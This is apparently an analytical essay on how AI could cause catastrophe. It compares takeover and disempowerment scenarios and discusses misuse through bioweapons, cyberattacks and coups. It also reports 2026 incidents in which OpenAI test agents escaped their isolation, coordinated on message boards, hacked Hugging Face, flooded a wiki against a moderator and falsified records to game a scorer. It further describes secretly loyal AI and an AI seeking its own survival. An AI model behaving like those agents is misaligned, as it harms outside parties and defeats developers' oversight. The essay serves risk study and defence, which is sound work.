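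Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide this pathway into four steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, lose real influence, lose any realistic means of getting it back, and are then permanently disempowered. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. The pathway is easy to begin but hard to complete, because people who delegate a decision may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. The argument therefore depends mainly on the loss becoming irreversible, and the best way to interrupt the pathway is to keep alternatives to the AI available. A hospital that lets AI make its diagnoses can still reverse that decision if it keeps training doctors who can diagnose without it.

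Andrew Critch told a similar story about competing companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), where "multipolar" means that many powerful actors are involved. Companies adopt AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions, and the companies that let the tools make the decisions outperform the rest. The automated companies start trading mostly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web", and their human owners and directors can no longer follow what the companies do. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives do not include human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies keep using up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

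Critch argues that the process would continue even if owners who did not want to suffocate told their companies to stop, because a competitor would take the customers of any company that held back. The scenario therefore depends most on the assumption that owners and governments cannot agree on a common limit. This is a demanding assumption, since governments have sometimes imposed common limits on pollution when nobody's life was in immediate danger. It becomes more plausible if the companies are spread across rival countries or have taken over most of the work of advising governments.

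Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide uses the same kind of mechanism, but in it robots gain legal rights. Language models handle most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common assistants from 2027. Many people think of their robots as friends, and by 2028 or 2029 people are arguing about whether robots are a slave race. More and more jurisdictions grant robots rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which improves the economy, and some countries then let AI systems run for office.

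In 2030 robots enter the workforce as legal persons. They soon produce and consume most of the economy's output, and they outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest but lack the money and votes to stop it. Farming ends, and most people starve within a few years.

Robots intentionally kill some violent protesters in this story, but the famine has a separate cause, so the story can still count as "unintentional". Its most doubtful assumption is that human voters would give away their majority in about two years. Many countries restrict voting by foreign residents, whom everybody accepts as persons, and could do the same for robots. A law that reserved enough land for food would also prevent the famine. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out remedies because someone would have to hold any power to prevent omnicide,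 and they regard the choice of who should hold it as political.

### A weapon that nobody can recall

People could also lose control of a system they built to do harm. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They think research on loss of control focuses too much on superintelligence, and research on the ethics of military AI too much on physical "killer robots". A robot that escapes control runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a program needs neither and can copy itself.

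The pathway starts with deterrence. Threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful means of coercion, so states have a reason to design their agents to attack those services. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government. Because rivals are doing the same, states deploy their agents before fully testing them. An agent escapes during development, or an attack goes further than its makers planned. Copies spread to computers around the world, and nobody can be sure they have removed every one. Dubber and Lazar think that, in the worst case, getting rid of them could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

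The assumption that matters most is that such an agent could keep running on computers whose owners do not want it there. Large AI models need a lot of computing power, and a model divided among distant machines runs slowly and unreliably. Dubber and Lazar accept this but call it an engineering problem that well-resourced states could probably solve within a few years. They also answer three objections:

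- **Autonomous agents are too fragile.** They reply that computer networks are more orderly than the physical world, and that much simpler programs have already caused enormous damage. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 could not adapt at all and still cost more than $14 billion.
- **Defenders would notice something so large.** Companies have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes until it was too late.
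- **States could ban such weapons.** A state can't prove what cyberweapons it has without making them useless, and stolen code spreads in a way that uranium does not.

The reply about a ban is weaker than the other two. Even if some states secretly broke a ban, it could still reduce the number of agents and so the number of possible escapes. Dubber and Lazar worry that a ban would also make defenders complacent. They prefer to stop the technology from spreading, for instance by not giving it to proxy forces, while developing defences and keeping manual controls and paper records for essential services. These last measures work against both an escaped agent and an attacker who fully controls the weapon.

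A disaster of this kind would be hard to classify as an accident or misuse. Suppose a state releases an agent to black out an enemy's power grid, and copies spread to a neutral country and black out its grid too. Under the definitions used here, the enemy's blackout is misuse and the neutral country's is an accident, although the same program caused both. If the agent had escaped from a laboratory before anyone gave an order, both blackouts would be accidents. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule of transferred intent, these differences would not matter if the state meant to kill somebody in an attack and almost everyone died as a result.

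The distinction is still useful when applied to each decision separately. The state chose to build a weapon against civilian services, and diplomacy or deterrence might change that choice. It also chose to let the weapon act and spread without approval, which is a matter of safe design. Even a government determined to keep its weapon has a strong interest in being able to call it back.

### The pathways side by side

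| Pathway | Speed | Number of AI systems | Need for deception | Need for physical infrastructure | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, "race" ending | About three years | Many copies of one company's AI, later joined by a Chinese one | Essential | Robots must be able to replace human workers | About the end of 2027, as leaders come to rely on Agent-5 |
| Christiano, faulty measurements | Gradual | Very many | None | Little beyond ordinary automation | No clear moment |
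| Christiano, sudden breakdown | Slow build-up, quick collapse | Many | Some systems hide what they seek | Society must already depend on automation | A crisis in which too much fails at once |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | Very many | None | Enough automation to make human work unnecessary | People lose any realistic way to regain influence |
| Critch, production web | Gradual | Many competing companies | None | Factories and mines that run without people | The companies become too well defended and too necessary to close |
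| Critch and Tsimerman, unintentional story | Less than a decade | Very many robots | None | Robots and their power supply | Robots outnumber human voters and consumers |
| Dubber and Lazar | Years to build, then rapid escape | One weapon in many copies | It must hide from defenders | Only other people's computers | Copies spread too widely for anyone to find them all |

These pathways differ more in deception than in speed. A reliable way to detect an AI system's hidden aims would probably stop Agent-4, but it would not help against the production web, where the systems have no hidden aims. A rule reserving land and water for people would help against the production web but would do little to stop Agent-5, which writes the government's advice.

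In most of the stories, people also lose control well before the worst harm. *AI 2027* puts two and a half years between the last realistic chance to intervene and the mass killing, and for most of that time people are richer and healthier than ever. Anyone who waited for AI to do something terrible before switching it off would be too late. The useful evidence about these pathways will therefore mostly concern their early steps, and some of that evidence appeared in 2026.

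### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program in a particular way and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution.

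OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of those with the hardest tasks found ways to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group, spend six days investigating on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

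The agents attacked Hugging Face for a petty reason: they hoped to find clues about how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked and how to fool it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that understanding the scorer seemed to matter more than stealing answers.

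The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the agents could also have changed Hugging Face's private source code. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The damage was therefore small compared with the damage in any of the pathways above, though it affected a company that had no part in the test.

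OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, some of which Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed the holes it found. The people in charge of that response did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm and four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied it to these tests.

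### The German wiki

A second incident had begun earlier but became public later. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported that AI agents had been using a dormant German wiki for programmers as a message board. Willison (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents were working on time-limited research tasks and left answers for one another. They started posting on the wiki on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

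These agents were allowed to use the web but not to write on other people's sites, so they did not break out the way the Hugging Face agents did. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that their posts overwhelmed the small wiki and that the agents worked against the moderator's attempts to remove them. The wiki was offline when SecurityWeek wrote about it. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment.

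OpenAI had known for weeks. Unnamed people cited by Reuters, which Willison quotes, said that OpenAI kept the matter quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and that some employees, including legal advisers, resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also reported the late disclosure. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that, within a week of the first report, volunteers had found more websites where AI agents had gathered.

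### How far along the pathways these incidents went

Both incidents are accidents under the definition used here, because nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company or flood a wiki. They resemble the opening steps of *AI 2027* fairly closely. In the scenario, training rewards success so strongly that Agent-4 treats all other rules as annoying constraints. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Christiano's concern about measurement fits even better, because the agents pursued a score at the expense of the skill it was supposed to measure.

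The evidence on whether many copies would act together is mixed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. At the attack's height, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board joined in, even though they had noted that it was out of bounds. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated until another wrote "GO", which it took as permission. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Agent-4's copies in *AI 2027* are far more united than these agents were.

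The agents also did not show the long-term plan that *AI 2027* depends on. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its assigned objective far beyond what researchers intended. That is largely right, though OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group. Access and information are useful for almost any purpose, and an agent that collects them for their own sake is slightly more like Agent-4.

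The evidence of deception is similar. At least a fifth of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. But wherever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found no agent that wrote about fooling people. A system that learns to deceive a scorer has learned part of what Agent-4 does, but this doesn't give it a reason to deceive its developers about its aims.

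People also kept the ability to shut the agents down. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, locked away the main model and paused some of its training. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee made the opposite choice, but it had weaker evidence and a rival two months behind. OpenAI's behaviour in May and early July was less reassuring, because the first people to see the warning signs did not get them to those who could have acted.

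The incidents provide little evidence about gradual disempowerment or the production web, which concern what happens when whole economies come to rely on AI. They are more relevant to the argument of Dubber and Lazar, who in 2025 regarded autonomous decision-making as the weakest part of a military cyber agent. A year later, OpenAI's agents planned and carried out an attack over several days without a human directing them. But they did so from OpenAI's computers, and activity on the message board fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. The assumption that an agent could survive on other people's machines remains untested.

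The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns that people may then use them to carry out such attacks on purpose.

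## How misuse could unfold

The attack on Hugging Face would have been misuse if a person had ordered it. That person would have had to want the damage, obtain the models and get around the developer's safeguards, so a misuse story has to explain more about people than an accident story does. A review by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives examples at several scales. A small group might use AI research to build a superweapon in secret, a government might use AI tools to make totalitarian rule permanent, and states might fight a war of extinction with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want.

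Most of these pathways pass through the same five stages:

1. Intent: someone wants to cause the harm, or is willing to risk it.
2. Knowledge: they work out how.
3. Materials or access: they get the equipment, money, passwords or positions they need.
4. Execution: they carry out the plan, and it works.
5. Failure of defences: nobody detects, stops or contains the attack in time.

AI can help greatly at one stage of an attack and be almost useless at the next. People also start with different motives and resources. A lone attacker may want to cause harm but have no laboratory, while a government has laboratories but usually doesn't want to use them for an attack.

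### Individuals and small groups

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, companies sell access to realistic simulated worlds, which people use for business, science and entertainment. Some users commit atrocities there for fun, and leaderboards rank the most shocking. Killing all humanity becomes a common joke and, for some, a serious wish. Some want revenge for genocides or damage to the environment, some want to end suffering, and others want AI to start afresh without people. Several groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulation with their AI systems, and then carry it out.

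The story explains intent at length but passes quickly over the other stages. Critch and Tsimerman accept that such a plan could normally fail at many points, and they rely on rehearsal in simulation to remove them all. But a simulation is limited by what its makers know, and this one would have to predict how suppliers, police and health authorities would react if they became suspicious. The attackers would also still need real materials.

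Biological weapons are the most common example of how AI could let a few people kill a great many. AI could help most with knowledge, since a model can explain published research, suggest a plan and help work out why an experiment failed. It can't supply a laboratory, the biological material or practical skill. Even if an attacker had all of these, doctors, vaccines and public health agencies could still limit the harm.

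According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help even a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out such help from its current models, and has put stronger restrictions on them. This doesn't mean that a novice could make a weapon with one of these models.

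Tests of a model alone leave out the person using it. A better way to find out whether AI helps non-experts is to give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with harmless laboratory work. If the first group wrote better plans but finished no more of the work, AI would have made up for their lack of knowledge but not their difficulty in carrying out the work.

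### Scientists and their institutions

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, not novices, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

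| What the user was working on | What Anthropic's safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research at a military institute that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked all the requests at first | Later, editing of the research and code that sent sensitive requests to other companies' models |
| Several weeks of planning for research on a virus that could cause a pandemic | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models | Mainly clerical help with study design and data |
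| A grant application for research on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Did not block it | A complete draft in about an hour |
| A catalogue of natural toxins, and software to modify them, with medical aims | Largely did not interfere | Help in building both |
| The redesign of toxins by computer for a national research programme | Largely did not interfere | Help with the research and with progress reports, which the user wanted kept vague |

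The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests more success than Anthropic had. The company eventually banned the accounts in all five cases, but in three of them its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, let most of the work through. In the last two cases the classifiers worked as designed, because Anthropic built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The platform behind the first case was back within days of its ban.

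Most of these scientists already had knowledge, and at least some had laboratories and biological material. As far as anyone knows, the missing stage was intent, which is very hard for a company to judge from a conversation because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. When only a few leaders of an institution intend harm and everyone else works in good faith, a safeguard that looks for people with bad intentions would miss most of the staff.

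Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that state-supported researchers want these models enough to disguise their location and identity, and that AI saves them time. Anthropic does not conclude that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access to AI capable of this level of biological research. Anthropic has come to a similar view about the most advanced biological capabilities. Under such a rule, a company could check users' identities or employers before granting access, instead of guessing at their motives. The rule would also shut out some honest scientists and let in anyone whose institution had deceived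 the company.

The present compromise has a similar drawback. When a classifier flags a risky request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so some legitimate users get worse help. Opus 5 is also the model that drafted the virus researcher's grant application in an hour.

### Breaking into a network

AI can help with more stages of a cyberattack than of an attack that needs a laboratory. The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to take over a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately planted a weak route in its earlier test networks, but not in this one.

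GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

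AISI ran the test under conditions that favoured the attacker. It switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic security controls but no security team to spot and respond to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, in effect they started with a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

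The result is evidence mainly about knowledge and the part of execution that happens inside a network. The models formed theories about where the network might be weak, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier test networks. The test doesn't show whether they could have broken in from outside, stayed hidden from a security team or caused serious damage once they had control. AISI plans to test entry from outside and attacks from a foothold separately. It also regards the result as a minimum, since a model that passes a test may be capable of more.

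Real products are still harder in some respects. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reports attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

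An attacker also needs access to such a model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. This obstacle may not last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, though it warns that open-weight developers may not match the most recent jumps. If the 2025 gap held, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about May and September 2027.

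Anthropic reports that political activists, criminals and a Russian espionage group have each already used Claude to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuild it until they couldn't detect it. This is evidence about how defences fail, a stage that AISI's test mostly left out, although evading an automatic detector is easier than evading a team of people looking for the intruder.

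*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. For now, AI-assisted attacks mostly hurt organisations that neglect basic precautions, and organisations that repair known flaws quickly are still fairly well protected. But the repairs have to be complete. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in.

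Most of the harm in Anthropic's cyber cases was theft, spying and extortion. One group that broke into an energy company claimed it could control the current in customers' car chargers, which comes closer to the blackout in the earlier example. But to black out a region, the group would also have to overload the grid, get past its automatic protections and act faster than staff could respond. Models that can take over an office network have not yet been shown to be capable of any of this.

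### Seizing power from inside

In *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. These people already have much of the access that a terrorist lacks. Their main obstacle comes at the execution stage, because even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse to obey.

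Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. They identify three ways it could make a coup easier. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

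Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament. Today, officers might refuse, delay or warn the public. If AI systems ran the army's drones and communications and obeyed the president alone, few people would be able to refuse. An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone else without the president's knowledge. An employee of an AI developer might train a system to serve its users faithfully until that employee gave it an order. The government would then install the system, believing it was ordinary software.

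These two versions call for different precautions. A legal rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders would help against the president, provided the president couldn't have the system retrained. It would do little against the employee, whose system would appear to follow the rule until the day of the coup. Detecting a secret loyalty requires someone independent to examine how the developer trained the system. Giving several institutions access to equally capable AI would help in both cases, because the plotters would face opponents with similar tools.

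The argument is strongest if AI can do physical as well as intellectual work. Without robots or autonomous weapons, plotters still need people to guard buildings and make arrests, and many of those people could refuse. But if the plotters replace everyone who might object, they have few people left to watch the AI, and a misaligned system could take power for itself.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine a company gaining military power without planning a coup. By 2029, robotics companies in their story can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Legislatures can't agree on how to regulate the companies, and employees who distrust the government become more loyal to their employer. Then one company destroys a foreign country's spy drones and attacks the country in return without permission. The company's own government sends in the police, the company secretly launches a cyberattack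 on the government, and armed conflicts break out between companies and governments around the world. A desperate company then releases a biological weapon, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

In this story, robots make it possible to get the materials for a biological weapon, and the intent develops gradually out of fear. The hardest step comes much earlier, when governments allow private companies to acquire something like an army of robots. A state that licensed or inspected large robot fleets could interrupt this sequence years before anyone considered a biological weapon.

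Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story in which the intent is an AI's. It is an accident under the definition used here, but it depends on an insider, much as a coup does. An AI system that writes social media posts wants to survive and decides that it needs wider abilities. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who copies a more powerful system for it, partly for the money and partly out of fear. The two systems then take over the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them and win the war that follows, but the systems eventually build an economy that doesn't need people and use the survivors as raw material. The takeover in this story could not happen if no employee were able to copy the more powerful system alone.

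### States that automate their threats

A state can have weapons, experts and money without AI. It is usually held back by leaders who don't want a catastrophic war and can still stop a small one. The war between drone fleets in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy shows how automation could weaken both restraints.

In the story, robots and cheap solar power make countries rely less on trade, so they have less to lose by fighting one another. Governments then replace soldiers with drones, partly to save lives, and AI takes over command because no human can direct tens of millions of drones at once. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening the drones' rules for retaliation. Once the fleets are fighting, a leader who wants to stop looks weak at home, and the drones can keep fighting even as the population dies.

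*Automated Warfare*, a similar story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), emphasizes mistrust more. Military leaders know that a malfunction could start a war, and they would prefer every country to automate less. But a new weapon leaves them little time to respond, and they don't trust their rivals to hold back. Once the attacks begin, people can't find the source of the problem because they can't see how the AI systems make decisions.

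The two stories suggest different ways to prevent the war. Fixed rules of retaliation can be read and tested, so two governments could compare theirs, or at least simulate how they would interact, and build in a delay. If neither side understood how its own systems reached their decisions, those measures wouldn't be enough, and people would have to keep control of the decision to attack. Each side would do that only if it believed the other was doing the same.

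Both stories also need an explanation of how a war of machines could kill almost everyone. Drones need fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and Critch and Tsimerman rely on automated mines and factories to provide them. If people still ran some of the supply chain, the war would slow down when they stopped working. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke discuss barriers and disincentives to using swarms of autonomous weapons in this way, and separately consider how AI could make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear war would need fewer new machines because the weapons already exist, and AI would only have to contribute to the decision to use them.

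Small groups are already trying to build some of the components. Anthropic banned a team of Russian freelancers who had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the swarm to choose targets, including people, and to order detonation without human approval. They tested parts of the software on real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. A group in Yemen got further and test-launched a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. AI did much of the work of a software team for both groups, but they still had to make the weapons work in the physical world.

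### The hardest remaining step

AI help with one stage of an attack can greatly raise the danger without making a successful attack likely. A hypothetical attacker who already has the intent might have a 0.1 chance of acquiring the knowledge, then a 0.2 chance of getting the materials, a 0.05 chance of carrying out the plan, and finally a 0.2 chance that the defences fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.0002 chance of success, or 1 in 5,000. If AI raises the first figure from 0.1 to 0.9, the attacker becomes nine times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still only about 1 in 560. The overall chance cannot exceed that of the least likely step, so even if AI removed every other obstacle, it could not rise above 1 in 20 while the chance of carrying out the plan remained 0.05.

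This is much less reassuring when there are many attackers. If 100 people made independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise from about 2 per cent to 16 per cent. AI might also lead more people to try, by making a plan that once seemed impossible look practical. But defenders learn from failed attempts, so later attackers should find it harder.

The hardest step also differs for each kind of attacker. A novice using a biology model still has to succeed in the laboratory, and a scientist who has a laboratory usually doesn't want to hurt anyone. A hacker may take over a company's network and still be unable to turn off the power. The hardest step for a coup leader has traditionally been getting thousands of people to obey, and sufficiently capable AI could remove that obstacle.

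## Whether detail lets experts test claims about risk

A specialist can check whether a novice could finish a piece of laboratory work, or whether soldiers would obey an unlawful order. Nobody can check "AI might kill us all" in the same way. The case for detail as an aid to testing rests on four premises:

1. A vague claim about risk hides the assumptions it depends on.
2. Writing out the steps exposes those assumptions.
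3. Specialists can check the exposed steps.
4. Later events can show which steps were right.

The first premise is the least controversial. The AI Futures Project gave it as a reason for writing *AI 2027*, complaining that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that many people talk about an AI takeover without "gaming out what that would actually look like". Reassuring claims can be just as vague. People who say "society will adapt" assume that society will have enough time, but they rarely estimate how much time would be enough.

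### What writing the steps exposes

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, gives the fullest defence of the second premise. Scenario scrutiny means testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible course of events in which it makes the world better. The post lists six weaknesses this can reveal.

| Weakness | What the writer discovers | Example |
|---|---|---|
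| Applause lights | The proposal is little more than an appeal to values that nobody opposes | "Democratic, multinational development of AGI", with no account of who would build what |
| Bad analogies | The new case differs from the old one where it matters | Retraining workers, as after earlier waves of automation, although AGI could also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Uninterrogated consequences | The plan stops at its goal | Beating China to AGI, with no idea of what to do with a one-year lead |
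| Optimistic assumptions and unfollowed incentives | Somebody in the story ignores their own interests for no reason | Two countries sign a safety agreement and neither looks for a way out |
| Inconsistencies | Two parts of the plan don't fit together | A pause that depends on technology nobody has built |
| Missing what's important | The measure works but leaves the main danger untouched | A law making AI developers liable for harm, in a world like that of *AI 2027* |

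The example of the pause comes from the team's own work on a scenario about what the American government should do. They wanted the United States and China to agree to stop development before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. Then they realised that each country would need a way to verify that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They say this also changed which policies they think governments should pursue now.

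Someone could have found the same gap without a story, by asking "How would each side know?" But a list of requirements might have included verification without showing that work on it had to start years before the pause. Writing a story also raises questions the writer had not thought of, because the writer has to decide what happens next.

The team recommends asking at each point whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. One reader objected that this test fails for leaders who act out of ego or on a whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The post allows for actors who misjudge their interests, as long as the writer states why. That answers the objection in principle, but a writer who can cite a leader's ego whenever the plot requires it can justify almost any plan.

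The result of scrutiny also depends on the scenario. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either keep using a system it can't trust or lose its lead to a Chinese rival, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to change its choice. If the main danger is misuse, the courts will still function after an attack, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. AI Futures Project accepts this, and also accepts that a modest measure need not solve the whole problem. It suggests that writers test such a measure by adding it to the future they already expect. If nothing changes, they should look for a future in which the measure would help and ask how much they had to distort the scenario to reach it. Scrutiny can therefore show that a policy doesn't fit a threat model, but it can't show which of the two to give up.

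A plausible scenario does not prove much about a proposal either. The post treats one as a minimum requirement that "isn't enough" on its own, like the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client can reasonably demand without having to award the contract. Even this requirement may be too strict, because someone who knows little about how governments work might fail to write a plausible story about a good policy. The post also lists several drawbacks of the method, such as debates that get stuck on minor details.

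Writers can also skip over a weak step without noticing, so it helps to have other people act out the events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, presented participants with a crisis called "Robot Insurgency". The participants prioritised three capabilities: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. A government can check whether it has these without first deciding how likely a robot insurgency is.

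### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

The third premise is that specialists can check the steps once somebody has written them down. The most direct attempt is another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to disprove the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and changes to the climate, and did not count a catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild the population.

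Nuclear war failed the test. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads, too few for the explosions to reach everyone in such a large and spread-out population, or to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team concluded that even if an AI chose the targets that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people, a disease would have to kill all but about one in two million. The team thought a deliberate attack might kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. According to The Sociable's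 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

The calculation about survivors is a little too reassuring, because 800,000 people scattered across the world in small groups are not the same as a few thousand living together with food, tools and medical knowledge. The report mentions part of this problem, warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

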